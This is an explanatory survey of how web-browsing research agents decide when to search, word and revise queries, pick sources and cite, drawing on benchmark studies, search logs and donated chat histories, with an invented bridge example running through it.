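# How web-browsing research agents search, choose sources and cite

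## What a web research agent does

A web research agent is a language model that searches the web over several steps and writes an answer or a report from what it finds. A language model, the kind of program that runs a chatbot, produces text by predicting what comes next. Without tools, it can draw only on what it learned during training, but a search tool lets it send a query, read the results, perhaps open a page, and send a better query if the page falls short. Earlier designs, called retrieval-augmented generation, typically fetched documents once, and the model wrote from those. *Deep Research*, a survey of the field by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), describes the earlier systems as passive and the newer ones as active, because an agent plans its own searches and changes them as evidence comes in.

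*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), an early example from OpenAI, gave the language model GPT-3 a text-only browser and trained it with human feedback to search Bing, follow links and quote passages as references. Companies including OpenAI released products called "deep research" in 2024 and 2025. By 2026 search had become routine in ordinary chatbots. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that a growing share of replies from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek involved a web search.

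### One question from start to finish

Suppose a user asks when the swing bridge in Orrisby, an invented town, reopened after repairs and how much they cost. To answer, the agent must decide whether to search, how to word the query, which pages to open, when to stop, what to cite, and how confident to sound.

The model could reply from memory, but it is likely to get details about a small-town bridge wrong, so it searches. It shortens the question to a query, "Orrisby swing bridge repair reopening date cost". The search returns five results, each with a title, a web address and a snippet, which is a short extract from the page. The results are a county newspaper article, an encyclopedia entry, a tourist site, a boating forum and a builder's brochure. The newspaper article is listed first and its snippet mentions £2.1 million, so the agent opens it and ignores the other four.

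The article, from March 2018, gives the council's budget as £2.1 million, the contractor as Dallow Marine, and the expected reopening as the following spring. Because this is only a planned date, the agent searches again for "Dallow Marine Orrisby bridge reopened 2019". The user's question didn't include the contractor's name; the agent took it from the article. The new results include a council notice, whose snippet gives 14 September 2019 as the day the bridge reopened to traffic. The agent stops searching without opening the notice. It writes that the bridge reopened on 14 September 2019 after a repair costing £2.1 million, citing the notice for the date and the newspaper article for the cost.

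The date in the answer is probably well sourced, but the cost is a budget figure from before the work began, and the job then ran months late. The agent states both without qualification. A user who clicks the second link will find the cost on the page, but would also have to notice when the article was published to see the problem.

Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, call this kind of task deep search, where the hard part is finding a specific fact. A request for a report on how small towns pay for old bridges would be deep research, which is difficult because the agent must reconcile many sources and organise them into a text. Zhang and colleagues divide deep research into planning, developing questions, exploring the web and writing the report. Both kinds of work involve the same six decisions, but an agent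 writing a report makes them many more times, and an early mistake can affect more of the later work.

### The loop, the harness and the search engine

Stripped down, the agent needs very few tools. Yu and colleagues give it three actions: search, fetch a page, and stop. Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, write the loop that joins such actions as a rule for choosing the next step. At step *t* the model has before it a history *h*ₜ, which contains the question and all the earlier reasoning, actions and results. From this it produces a new piece of reasoning τₜ and an action *a*ₜ:

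(τₜ, *a*ₜ) ~ π( · | *h*ₜ)

Here π, the policy, is the model's probabilities of taking each possible step given that history. The sign ~ means that the model draws its step from those probabilities, so the same question can lead to different runs. If the action is a search or a fetch, the tool returns an observation *o*ₜ (such as a list of results or the text of a page), which joins the history, and the loop repeats.

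The full record of one run, called a trajectory, includes the agent's reasoning, queries, search results, opened pages and final answer. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, calls this record a transcript and lists "trace" and "trajectory" as synonyms. Some trajectories end without an answer because a tool fails, the run reaches a limit, or the accumulated text exceeds what the model can process at once.

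The harness is the software and instructions around the model. It includes the tools, the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's question), the limits and the way the growing history is handled. Harnesses differ in ways that affect what the model can do. WebGPT's harness restarted the model after every command with only a written summary of what had gone before. Liu and Zhu's harness keeps the running history and cuts a run off after 128 turns or 150 minutes. It returns five results per query, with up to 512 tokens of text each (a token is a word or a piece of one), so the model cannot open a sixth result for any query.

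The agent's search tool sends queries to a search engine, and the agent normally works from the results. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) replayed 651 questions through OpenAI's API. One search call sent about four queries and returned a single merged and re-ranked list. All 22,315 web addresses that the model cited had appeared in its search results. In real chats, however, Amani and colleagues found that up to about 5% of the addresses cited on a platform had not appeared in the results. They also found that the chatbots' search engines returned from about five addresses per query for DeepSeek to about fourteen for ChatGPT.

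### Habits, abilities and rankings

A habit is a tendency that recurs across questions in a given harness. The agent left the council notice unopened in one run, which could have been chance. It would be a habit if the same agent repeatedly answered from pages it hadn't opened, on questions about bridges, tax rules and football results.

The words "in a given harness" are needed because the same model can behave differently in different harnesses. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) compares a chat interface with the API on the same prompts. On questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, only 4% of the cited URLs appeared in both. Ordinary variation between runs may explain part of that difference, though the comparison pooled three runs on each side. Amani and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the model and its instructions by giving one OpenAI model the search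 instructions written for another, and found that both affected how often it searched. Behavior attributed to "ChatGPT" may therefore result from instructions in its system prompt.

Habit also differs from ability. An agent may be able to open two pages and compare their figures when a user tells it to, but not do so unprompted. Telling it to compare sources is one way to find out whether it lacks the ability or only the habit. If the instruction fixes the problem, the agent already had the ability.

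The search engine's ranking is easy to mistake for a habit of the agent, because it shapes what the agent appears to prefer. An agent may cite no forums simply because the engine returned none. The engine can also change how much an agent searches. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-5 on the same questions with two engines. With the better engine, it answered 70.1% correctly instead of 55.9%, with slightly fewer searches. Anyone comparing the habits of two models has to use the same engine for both, or at least record what each model's engine returned.

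Some habits come from the harness's instructions and others from training, in particular reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and a scoring rule gives each attempt a number called the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the model to make what it did in the high-scoring attempts more likely. For search agents, Zhang and colleagues note, a common choice is an outcome reward, which scores only the final answer, here for correctness and format, and not the steps leading to it. Had the Orrisby question been a training exercise with "14 September 2019, £2.1 million" on the answer sheet, the run would have earned full marks without opening the notice, so a more careful run could not have scored higher.

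### How researchers observe habits

*Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) analyses server logs from DeepResearchGym, an open-source search service that outside agents call. The logs cover 14.44 million requests from June to December 2025. Each entry holds little more than the query, the time, the number of documents requested and a client address, so the researchers had to rebuild the sessions. They grouped queries from the same address that continued one line of inquiry, with at most ten minutes between consecutive queries, which gave 3.97 million sessions. They also had to reconstruct what each agent received by resending the queries, which works because DeepResearchGym searches frozen copies of the web.

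The log records real traffic on a large scale, but it has no field marking an answer as right or wrong. It also omits the client's model, prompt and memory. An agent that sends almost the same query five times may be stuck or may be checking its evidence, and we can't tell which from the log. The requests also came from only 558 client addresses, so a few busy users could strongly affect the averages, even though the queries cover a wide range of subjects.

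Donated conversations come closer to everyday use. European data-protection law entitles people to a copy of the personal data a platform holds on them. Amani and colleagues recruited 613 users through Prolific, a site for paid study participants. These users requested their chat histories and donated 171,264 conversations, 84% of them from ChatGPT. The exports include the prompt, the queries, the addresses returned, the citations and the reply, where the platform exposes them.

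They do not include the model's hidden reasoning or the engine's ranking rules. They can show that a chatbot passed over a page, but not whether the model judged it poor or never properly read it. Everyday conversations also lack reference answers to grade against. Amani and colleagues sent the same 1,000 prompts from the ChatGPT users to models from four companies and had another language model grade the replies on a five-point scale. On a sample of 30, its grades fell within one point of the typical human grade in 67% to 77% of cases, depending on the quality being graded. Because this agreement is loose, small differences between the models' scores deserve little weight.

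Researchers can't tell from logs or donated chats what an agent could have found but didn't. To learn that, they need a fixed collection of documents with human relevance labels. Chen and colleagues began with BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 hard questions with short answers. They gave each question and its answer to o3, an OpenAI model, and had it look for web pages supporting every clue. Fourteen university students then spent more than 400 hours checking the evidence and marking the passages that supported each clue. They also labelled the documents sufficient to derive the right answer as gold documents. A gold document need not contain the answer word for word. For example, if the question asks how many papers a researcher has published, a home page that lists seven papers qualifies. The final collection has 830 questions and 100,195 documents, including pages added because they look relevant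 but do not help.

Liu and Zhu ran six models with the same harness and search engine. These labels let them check, for every wrong answer, whether a gold document had ever appeared in the search results, without needing a language model to judge.

The drawback is that this setup is less like the live web, where pages change, links die and sites compete for position. Liu and Zhu repeated part of their analysis with a live search service to see whether the findings still held. About a third of the original questions were also dropped, mostly because o3 found no evidence, a page would not download, or the students could not complete the chain of support. The remaining questions therefore probably lean towards those whose evidence is easier to find. The snippets are also longer than the line or two of text on an ordinary results page. Chen and colleagues calculated that for 86.5% of the questions,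 the first 512 tokens of at least one gold document already contain the answer. An agent may therefore open few pages because it has no need to, which would be less true with ordinary snippets.

Finally, researchers can build an artificial web, which allows experiments that logs and donated chats do not. For *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) had GPT-5 write four fictional worlds, with 15,476 articles on 77 sites, about organisations and court cases that do not exist. Models cannot have memorised facts about them, because they were invented for the study. As a further check, the researchers dropped any question that GPT-5 answered correctly without tools in at least two of four tries. Because they know which articles are false and control the order of the results, they can run a question under ordinary conditions, run it again with one false article at the top of the first list of search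 results, and attribute the difference to that article. They repeat each condition ten times per question to average out chance.

People using the same search tool answered 93% of a small sample correctly even with the false article present, so the task is solvable. But a language model wrote all the text, and Shah and Ozgur acknowledge that its style may be more uniform than that of real sites. The worlds contain no images and no publishers that a model could know from its training. An agent that relies on familiar names on the real web therefore has to judge every site from scratch, and may behave differently. The six models they tested all date from 2025 or earlier.

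## How agents word and revise their queries

An agent has to turn the user's request into a search query. In the donated chat histories that Amani and colleagues collected, nearly 80% of users' prompts were longer than 20 words, while almost all of the chatbots' search queries had fewer than about 15. Those queries were still long compared with the two to four words that people typically type into a search engine.

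A prompt that triggers a search usually leads to more than one query. The average was 4.55 queries for Grok, 3.07 for ChatGPT, 2.63 for DeepSeek and 1.80 for Claude. These figures reflect both the chatbots' habits and the questions their users asked. The samples are also uneven, as the donated ChatGPT histories contain 42,273 replies with a web search, compared with 1,696 for Claude. The DeepSeek figure is the least certain because DeepSeek's exports leave out the queries, according to an appendix to the study.

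An agent can send several queries in parallel before it reads any results, or send them in series, one at a time. Parallel queries cover several angles quickly, but the agent has to word them all before it has learned anything. Searching in series takes more rounds, but the agent can use a name it has just read in its next query. In the donated chats, ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek often sent queries in parallel, while Claude sent one at a time and went through more rounds.

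This difference partly disappeared when the researchers sent identical prompts to the four companies' models through their APIs. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.3 still sent parallel queries, while the Grok and DeepSeek models now sent one at a time. On the prompts for which all four models searched, Claude averaged 2.85 queries and GPT-5.3 averaged 2.12, the reverse of their order in the apps. The harness probably explains much of the change, though some of it may be due to the older models in the donated chats.

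### Four ways to change a query

After seeing the first results, an agent can make four kinds of follow-up query. It can narrow the query by adding a constraint such as a year (specialization), broaden it by removing one (generalization), ask about another facet of the same topic (exploration), or ask for the same thing in the same or nearly the same words (repetition). Ning and colleagues, who use these names, counted the four moves in the DeepResearchGym logs.

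| Move | Example from the logs | Share of moves | Overlap between the two result lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowing | "Recent climate data Durban" → "Average temperature in Durban 2025" | 21.8% | 22.6% |
| Broadening | "Key events that ended Hitler's dictatorship" → "Hitler's dictatorship" | 9.0% | 23.5% |
| Pivoting | "Headquarters of Oberoi Hotels" → "Parent company of Oberoi Hotels" | 37.1% | 7.4% |
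| Near-repetition | "Handi-Snacks parent company" → "Who owns Handi-Snacks" | 32.2% | 78.2% |

The last column gives the share of documents in either result list that appear in both. Agents get almost entirely new documents when they pivot and mostly the same ones when they repeat themselves.

GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, assigned the labels. A Google model gave the same label to 95% of a sample of 2,000 pairs, though people might disagree with both models. The shares come from about 339,000 moves in a sample of sessions with two to ten queries. Nearly half of all sessions in the logs contain only one query and therefore no moves.

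Broadening a query is the rarest move, whether the agent is looking for a fact, a method or an analysis. When agents do broaden a query, they narrow it again on the next step nearly half the time. In one logged session, the agent used a broader query to get from one branch of a topic to another. It narrowed a query about Napoleon's campaigns to Italy in 1796, removed those details, and then narrowed to the Egyptian expedition. Broadening is also the obvious fix when a query contains a wrong detail, such as the wrong year, because adding details won't remove the mistake. But the logs don't show how often agents needed to do this, so we can't say that they broaden too rarely.

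Near-repetition is most common in fact-seeking sessions, which make up 89% of the sample. It accounts for 33.7% of moves in these sessions, compared with 18.2% in sessions that call for analysis. In fact-seeking sessions, the share rises to 42.68% by step 9. The logs can't show whether these agents were stuck or checking an answer. The share may rise partly because agents that find their fact early stop searching, so only the longer sessions are counted at step 9. The traffic also comes from so few clients that one busy program automatically resending failed queries could inflate the percentages.

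Agents rarely change how many results they request. DeepResearchGym allows one to 100 documents per query, but about 92% of the traffic used one, five or ten, and the number changed during only 1.35% of sessions. The developers of each harness probably fixed the number in advance, in which case an agent can see more pages only by rewording its query.

Ning and colleagues compare each query only with the one just before it, so they have no separate label for returning to a query from several steps earlier. Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues (2026) count these returns in *A Picture of Agentic Search*. They recorded two open research agents, Search-R1 and AutoRefine, on about 205,000 questions from three public collections. The agents tended to alternate between a heavily changed query and an exact copy of an old one. They added or removed words only in the early steps, and started repeating their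 previous query at the third step.

Pezzuti and colleagues also tried a second search setup, which re-ranked the results with a stronger model, and the pattern barely changed. They conclude that the pattern comes more from the agents' size and training than from the quality of the search results. However, the agents' underlying models have only 3 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Today's leading models have far more and may get stuck less often.

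### Where the new words come from

In the Orrisby example, the agent read the contractor's name in a newspaper article and used it in its next query. Ning and colleagues wanted to know how often new words in a query could have come from earlier results in this way. Their measure, the context-driven term adoption rate, starts with the words that are in one query but not in the query before it:

*N* = Terms(*q*ₖ₊₁) \ Terms(*q*ₖ)

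Here *q*ₖ is the query at step *k*, and Terms gives its distinct words in lower case, leaving out common ones such as "the". The backslash means "except for those in". The rate is the share of these new words that also appear in the search results:

rate = |*N* ∩ *C*| / |*N*|

*C* is the set of words in all the documents returned up to step *k*. The sign ∩ means the words found in both sets, and the vertical bars mean the number of those words.

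In the Orrisby example, the agent first searched for "Orrisby swing bridge repair reopening date cost" and then for "Dallow Marine Orrisby bridge reopened 2019". The second query adds four words: "dallow", "marine", "reopened" and "2019". If the first set of results contains "dallow" and "marine" but neither of the other two, the rate is 2/4, or 50%.

The average across all moves in the sample is 54.35%, or 48.54% if *C* includes only the most recent results. This doesn't prove that agents took half of their new words from the evidence. The log doesn't include the user's question. In the Orrisby example, if the user had named Dallow Marine, the agent could have taken the name from the question, and the rate would still be 50%. Search engines also return pages on the topic of the query, and long pages on a topic contain many of the words that anyone would use to ask about it. Measuring how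 many matches are coincidental would require comparing the new words with pages from unrelated searches, and with pages on the same topic that the agent never received.

The measure can also miss evidence that an agent did use. The agent reasonably inferred "2019" from a March 2018 article in which the bridge was expected to reopen the following spring, but the measure counts the word as absent because "2019" doesn't appear in the article. It also counts synonyms of words in the source as absent.

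Queries that add no new words automatically score zero, which also lowers the average. "Hitler's dictatorship" in the table above therefore scores zero, whatever the agent had read. Exact repeats score zero too, which helps explain why near-repetitions average only 20.92%, compared with 78.35% for narrowing and 69.59% for pivoting. Leaving out near-repetitions raises the overall average from 54% to about 70%, so the overall figure depends heavily on how often agents repeat themselves.

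Amani and colleagues had access to the conversations, so they could check more possible sources for each word. In the first round of queries, about 30% of the words traced to the user's latest prompt and about 80% to the conversation history (the two overlap). According to the paper's main text, later queries increasingly take in words from earlier search results, but a breakdown by platform in an appendix, which leaves out DeepSeek, shows this clearly only for Grok. For ChatGPT and Claude, the conversation remained the main source and search results contributed little.

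These findings are compatible with the 54% from the DeepResearchGym logs. Words from the conversation often also appear in the search results, and Ning and colleagues didn't have the conversations, so they could only match those words to the results. Amani and colleagues acknowledge that they can't always tell whether an agent took a word from a page or the model already knew it.

They also found that queries became more specific over successive rounds. A language model rated how precisely each query identified a time, a place and a named entity (such as a person or company), and all three ratings rose. The two studies observed different agents and measured different things, so this finding may not conflict with the heavy repetition in the DeepResearchGym logs. In one version of the specificity analysis, a later query scores 1 if it is more specific and 0 otherwise, so an unchanged query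 and a broader one both score 0.

### Which habits accompany right answers

Researchers need to know which answers were right to connect these habits with success. Liu and Zhu's BrowseComp-Plus comparison includes that information for six open-weight models. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, checked the models' final answers against the correct ones.

All the agents used the same search engine, so differences in what they found must come from their queries. On average, gpt-oss-120b found 52.0% of a question's gold documents and GLM 5.1 found 78.7%. On the 366 questions where only some agents found a gold document, agents that found one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the others.

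Liu and Zhu classified each change of query by word overlap, which is the number of words two queries share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. They counted an overlap of at least 0.85 as a repeat and one below 0.25 as a pivot. They treated anything in between as the agent adding or dropping a constraint.

| Agent | Right answers | Search turns per question | Queries per search turn | Pivots | Repeats |
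|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 10.6 | 1.87 | 47.5% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 27.1 | 1.01 | 70.1% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 19.3 | 1.49 | 55.9% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2% | 12.4 | 1.74 | 44.1% | 0.4% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2% | 27.7 | 1.00 | 58.3% | 1.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0% | 31.8 | 1.00 | 46.6% | 5.0% |

The agent with the fewest right answers repeated queries most often, and the agent with the most right answers almost never did. All the repeat rates are far below the 32% in the DeepResearchGym logs. One reason is that the studies define repetition differently. Ning and colleagues count "Handi-Snacks parent company" and "Who owns Handi-Snacks" as a repetition because they mean the same thing. Liu and Zhu's rule counts the change as a pivot, because the queries share only one word out of five (an overlap of 0.2) if the hyphenated name is treated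 as one word. The definitions can't explain the whole gap, though, because near-repetitions in the logs have an average word overlap of 82%. The clients in the logs probably also repeat themselves more, either because they use weaker models or because their software resends queries.

Batching, or sending several queries in one turn, also tends to accompany right answers. Pivoting has little connection with them. Liu and Zhu measured these relationships with a rank correlation, which is +1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The correlation with the share of right answers is −0.83 for repetition, +0.75 for batching and +0.31 for pivoting.

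With only six agents, this is weak evidence. A rank correlation across six items has to reach about 0.89 in either direction to pass the usual 5% significance test, and none of the three correlations does. The ranking for repetition also depends mostly on small differences, since five of the agents repeat themselves on 1.5% of moves or fewer. Tongyi DeepResearch is also harder to compare with the others. It gave no answer in 38% of its runs, mostly because the accumulated text exceeded what the model could process, and about one in nine of its searches failed because the harness rejected the request's format.

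Liu and Zhu acknowledge this weakness and rely more on comparing agents on the same question, using 4,919 runs. A one-standard-deviation increase in repetition went with a 1.9-point drop in the chance of finding a gold document. The link between repetition and wrong answers disappeared once they accounted for how much of the gold evidence the agent had found, which fits the idea that repetition does harm by wasting chances to find evidence. However, the effect was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for each agent's overall strength, so repetition may just be more common in weaker models.

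Batching still had an advantage after both adjustments, of 2 to 4 percentage points per standard deviation. It is not essential, since Kimi K2.6 answered 69.2% of the questions correctly while sending almost all its queries singly. Liu and Zhu didn't test whether instructing an agent to batch improves its performance, so the advantage could come from something else that batching agents have in common. Such a test should be fairly easy to run.

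When agents disagreed on a question, those that got it right made 14 fewer searches on average than those that got it wrong. Agents probably search longer because they are failing, and late searches seldom add new evidence. Liu and Zhu also tested four of the agents on 200 questions with a live search service, and found the same mix of query moves in right and wrong runs.

### Settling on a candidate or trying many

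The two agents with the most correct answers search differently. GLM 5.1 tends to settle on a candidate early and check it against the clues, which Liu and Zhu call anchoring. Kimi K2.6 tends to go through many candidates. GLM 5.1 correctly answered 109 questions that Kimi K2.6 got wrong, and Kimi K2.6 correctly answered 68 that GLM 5.1 got wrong.

One question depends on identifying the author of a 2020 article, and its clues mention an interview with that author. GLM 5.1 searched for the interview, adding and dropping details from its queries until it identified the interviewer, which led it to the author, Anjuan Simmons. This took 37 searches over 19 turns, with no repeats. Kimi K2.6 instead guessed at later parts of the puzzle, trying a video game (Animal Crossing) and a life skill (patience). It changed direction 54 times over 90 searches and never found the author.

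Another question asks for a bird and gives clues about a state: the height of a building in its capital, its population growth, the year its governor married, and its border with a region of a neighbouring country. The state is Idaho and the bird is the mountain bluebird. Kimi K2.6 checked possible states and capitals, including Austin, Olympia, Sacramento and Phoenix, against the clues until it reached Idaho. GLM 5.1 took the border clue to mean that the answer could lie outside the United States. It settled on Uttarakhand in India, explained away the clues that didn't fit, and answered with the Himalayan monal.

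The two agents ran almost the same number of searches on the bird question, 37 and 38, so the difference lay in what they searched for. Anchoring works well if the clues single out one person or place, but a misread clue can send every later query in the wrong direction. Sweeping protects against an early mistake if the list of candidates is short, as with American states, but the list is too long to work through for something as open-ended as a life skill. An agent would do better to choose its approach to suit the question, though two hand-picked cases can't show whether any current agent does.

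### Searches that agents fail to make

An agent's queries can all look sensible and still omit a search the task required. Java, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Deep Research*, measure this with a benchmark called LiveDRBench. Its tasks include finding every research paper that uses a given set of datasets and identifying a flight incident from a description of the conditions. The researchers define the necessary queries for these tasks as the smallest set needed to discover and extract the requested information, then check how many of those queries each system covered.

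OpenAI's deep research system covered 66.0% of the necessary queries, Perplexity's 52.0% and Google's 46.8%. Sending many more queries did not guarantee better coverage. DeepResearcher, an open system, covered 53.4% with an average of about five queries that depended on earlier results and five that did not, while Google's system made 39 that did and 24 that did not.

Java and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is breadth, meaning the number of separate lines of search that a system opens. OpenAI's system fits that conclusion, with 64 independent queries and the best coverage. DeepResearcher fits it less well, because it covered more than Google's system with far fewer queries of either kind. Coverage also depends on which queries were listed as necessary, and an agent might reach the same answer with different ones. The commercial systems belong to the generation of Gemini 2.5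 and o4-mini, so the percentages no longer describe current products. The distinction between the number of queries and their coverage is still useful, because a system can do well on one and poorly on the other.

### When the user leaves something out

Sometimes an agent misses the right query because the user's question didn't contain enough information. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) began with two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and DR Tulu, an open research agent. From these, the team collected 203 cases in which a researcher reworded a question after seeing an answer. In 176 of them, the final version contained information that the original lacked. The missing information included scope (such as a period or place) in 45% of the 176 cases, precise terminology in 37%, and preferences about the answer (such as which things to compare)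 in 33%.

Wen and colleagues then had a language model remove the same kinds of information from questions in three existing benchmarks, and two of the researchers checked the results. In one question about the risk of bleeding in the brain, "NSAIDs", a class of anti-inflammatory drugs, became "pain relievers". The researchers gave the complete and vague versions to three agents: DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch, and GPT-5.4 with DR Tulu's tools. Another model scored every answer against the requirements of the complete question, which represented what the user wanted.

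When questions were vague, the agents' last query was further in meaning from their first, and they retrieved more documents that they hadn't seen before, but they didn't use those documents more in later queries. Fewer of the words in their queries came from the user's question, and more came from what Wen and colleagues take to be the model's own knowledge.

Their method for tracing words checks the user's question first, then the earlier queries, and then the retrieved documents, and credits each word to the first place it occurs. This avoids one problem with the term adoption rate, because a word that the user supplied can't count as coming from a document. Words that appear in none of these places count as the model's own.

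But removing words from the question changes this count even if the agent behaves the same way. Suppose an agent searches for "NSAIDs" after reading either version of the question about pain relievers. The word counts as the user's if the question was complete, but as the model's own if the question was vague and the word hasn't already appeared in a document, even though the agent has correctly worked out the technical term. Part of the shift towards the model's own knowledge may therefore come from the counting method. This method doesn't affect the finding that the searches spread more widely.

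The agents often failed to notice that information was missing, and when they did notice, they often carried on without asking the user. Their answers to vague questions met fewer of the original requirements, and leaving out just one important detail could cause a significant drop. Yet in the two agents for which Wen and colleagues could measure this, the cited sources supported the claims about as well as when the questions were complete. A user who checked only the citations would probably not notice that the agent had guessed the missing details.

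## When agents start and stop searching

Before an agent writes a query, it has to decide whether to search. When Amani and colleagues sent the same 1,000 prompts to four companies' models, GPT-5.3-chat searched the web on 140 of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash on 584, Grok-4.3 on 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825.

These counts are probably higher than in everyday use, because the researchers deliberately included 500 prompts that had originally led ChatGPT to search. Across all the donated histories, only about 6% of ChatGPT's replies involved a search. GPT-5.3-chat answered at least 360 of those 500 prompts without searching, so the versions of ChatGPT that first answered them probably searched more readily.

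### Instructions and the model

To test how much instructions affect how often a model searches, Amani and colleagues swapped the search instructions in three OpenAI models' system prompts. The table shows how many of the 1,000 prompts each model searched in response to after the swap.

| Model | GPT-5.3-chat's instructions | GPT-4.1-mini's instructions | o4-mini's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
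| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 145 | 169 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 407 | 417 | 440 |
| o4-mini | 478 | 640 | 634 |

When each model had its own instructions, o4-mini searched the web on 494 more prompts than GPT-5.3-chat did. Giving o4-mini the other model's instructions cut its count by 156, about a third of the gap. Giving GPT-5.3-chat o4-mini's instructions raised its count by only 29. Instructions therefore affect how often a model searches, but most of the gap remains when both models have the same ones.

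The system prompts came from unofficial copies on the web, so they may not match what OpenAI uses. The test also covers only one company's models, so we can't tell how far Claude's 825 searches depend on Anthropic's instructions.

### Whether searching improves the answer

To see whether the searches were worthwhile, Amani and colleagues disabled search and reran each model on the prompts where it had searched. GPT-5.6-luna, another OpenAI model, graded the answers from 1 to 5 on whether they were factually correct, complete and relevant.

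| Model | Prompts searched | Factuality with search / without | Completeness with / without | Relevance with / without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 / 2.81 | 3.52 / 2.56 | 4.06 / 3.26 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 / 2.50 | 3.50 / 2.91 | 3.74 / 3.48 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 / 3.30 | 4.13 / 3.57 | 4.24 / 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 / 3.41 | 3.47 / 3.30 | 3.72 / 3.85 |

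Searching helped GPT-5.3-chat, DeepSeek and Grok, although Grok's gain in relevance is small enough that it could be due to chance. With search, Claude's answers became slightly more complete but slightly less factual and less relevant.

On all three measures, the more prompts a model searched for, the less it gained on average. A model that searches for only 140 prompts probably does so where it most needs help, while one that searches for 825 will include many it could have answered from memory, so the pattern doesn't necessarily mean that Claude searches badly. Comparing the models only on prompts for which all four searched would be fairer.

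Claude's lower factuality score is also weak evidence that searching made its answers less accurate. The grader's scores matched people's only loosely, and least on factuality. Averaging over 825 prompts removes most random error but not a consistent bias. For example, a grader that tends to mark facts newer than its training data as wrong would give lower scores to answers that a search had brought up to date. A bias like that could easily produce Claude's 0.12-point drop. The other models' factuality gains, all above half a point, are harder to attribute to bias.

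All four models scored higher on the prompts they chose not to search for than on the rest, even when they searched to answer the rest. Amani and colleagues conclude that the models are good at judging when they don't need to search. But those prompts may have been easier. The researchers didn't rerun those prompts with search on, so the experiment can reveal needless searches but not cases where a model should have searched and didn't.

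### Four ways a search can go wrong

Suppose a user asks only what the Orrisby bridge repair finally cost, and the council has published accounts that give the figure.

Premature stopping means answering without the necessary evidence when further searching could have found it. The agent would be stopping prematurely if it reported the £2.1 million budget from the 2018 article as the final cost.

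Over-searching means continuing to search after the evidence is sufficient. For example, the agent might find the accounts, then run ten more searches that return the same accounts or articles that repeat their figure.

Persistence after failed retrieval means continuing to search because the agent hasn't found the evidence. Here the agent doesn't treat the budget as the final cost, so it keeps trying new queries, but none of them finds the accounts.

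An agent is cut off by a limit when the harness ends the run before the agent has answered. This can happen when the agent reaches its maximum number of turns or accumulates more text than the model can process.

To tell over-searching from persistence, we need to know whether the agent already had the evidence it needed. Counting searches isn't enough, because both produce long runs of searches that find little new information.

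### Missing evidence and misused evidence

Liu and Zhu could check this using BrowseComp-Plus's gold documents, which contain enough information to answer the question. They call an error a retrieval gap if the agent never found a gold document, and a utilization gap if it found at least one. In the Orrisby example, the agent has a retrieval gap if the accounts never appear in its results, and a utilization gap if they appear but it reports the budget anyway. They count a run that ends without an answer as wrong and classify it the same way.

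Retrieval gaps made up 51.6% to 64.1% of the errors for five of the six agents. The exception was Kimi K2.6, where utilization gaps made up 52.0% of errors. In most retrieval gaps, the agent had found none of the wider set of documents that the annotators marked as relevant evidence. It was probably searching in the wrong area and needed a new idea more than another version of the same query.

Some errors that count as utilization gaps may still be failures to find information. An error counts even if the agent never saw the answer because it was too far down a gold document to appear in the snippet and the agent didn't open the page. An error also counts if the agent found only one gold document, although the average question has 2.9. In 43.2% of gpt-oss-120b's utilization gaps, the agent had found only some of the question's gold documents.

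Liu and Zhu also suggest that 19.9% of Kimi K2.6's wrong answers and 18.6% of GLM 5.1's were marked wrong only because of formatting or small differences such as punctuation. They based this on how closely each answer resembled the correct text, which is a poor guide because a wrong answer can differ from the right one by a single character. "14 September 2019" and "15 September 2019" are different dates, but they score about 0.94 out of 1 on a standard version of the measure, well above the 0.85 that Liu and Zhu take to indicate a trivial difference.

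Agents would still make some errors even if they found all the evidence. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the relevant documents, it answered 87.5% of the questions correctly. GLM 5.1 and gpt-oss-120b, which searched for themselves, scored 13.4 and 49.5 percentage points lower. Part of each gap may come from differences in how well the models read, because GPT-4o answered in place of the original agents.

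### More searching and better answers

On BrowseComp-Plus, the agents that searched most weren't the most accurate. GLM 5.1 reached 74.1% accuracy with a median of 14 searches, while gpt-oss-120b reached 38.0% with a median of 33. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and DeepSeek V4 Pro searched about equally often, with medians of 19 and 21, but DeepSeek was much more accurate.

Liu and Zhu found a similar lack of connection in their smaller test on the live web. GLM 5.1 again answered the most questions correctly, 64.0%, and made the fewest searches and page visits, about 65 per question. DeepSeek V4 Pro made 81 and answered 61.5% correctly. Because the live pages had no human labels, the researchers used a language model to judge whether each agent had found enough evidence.

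Researchers divided each BrowseComp-Plus run into episodes to see what the extra searches contributed. An episode is one search plus any pages the agent opens before the next search. It adds new evidence if it turns up a document that the annotators marked as evidence and that the agent hasn't already found. Depending on the agent, 77.5% to 93.6% of episodes added no new evidence.

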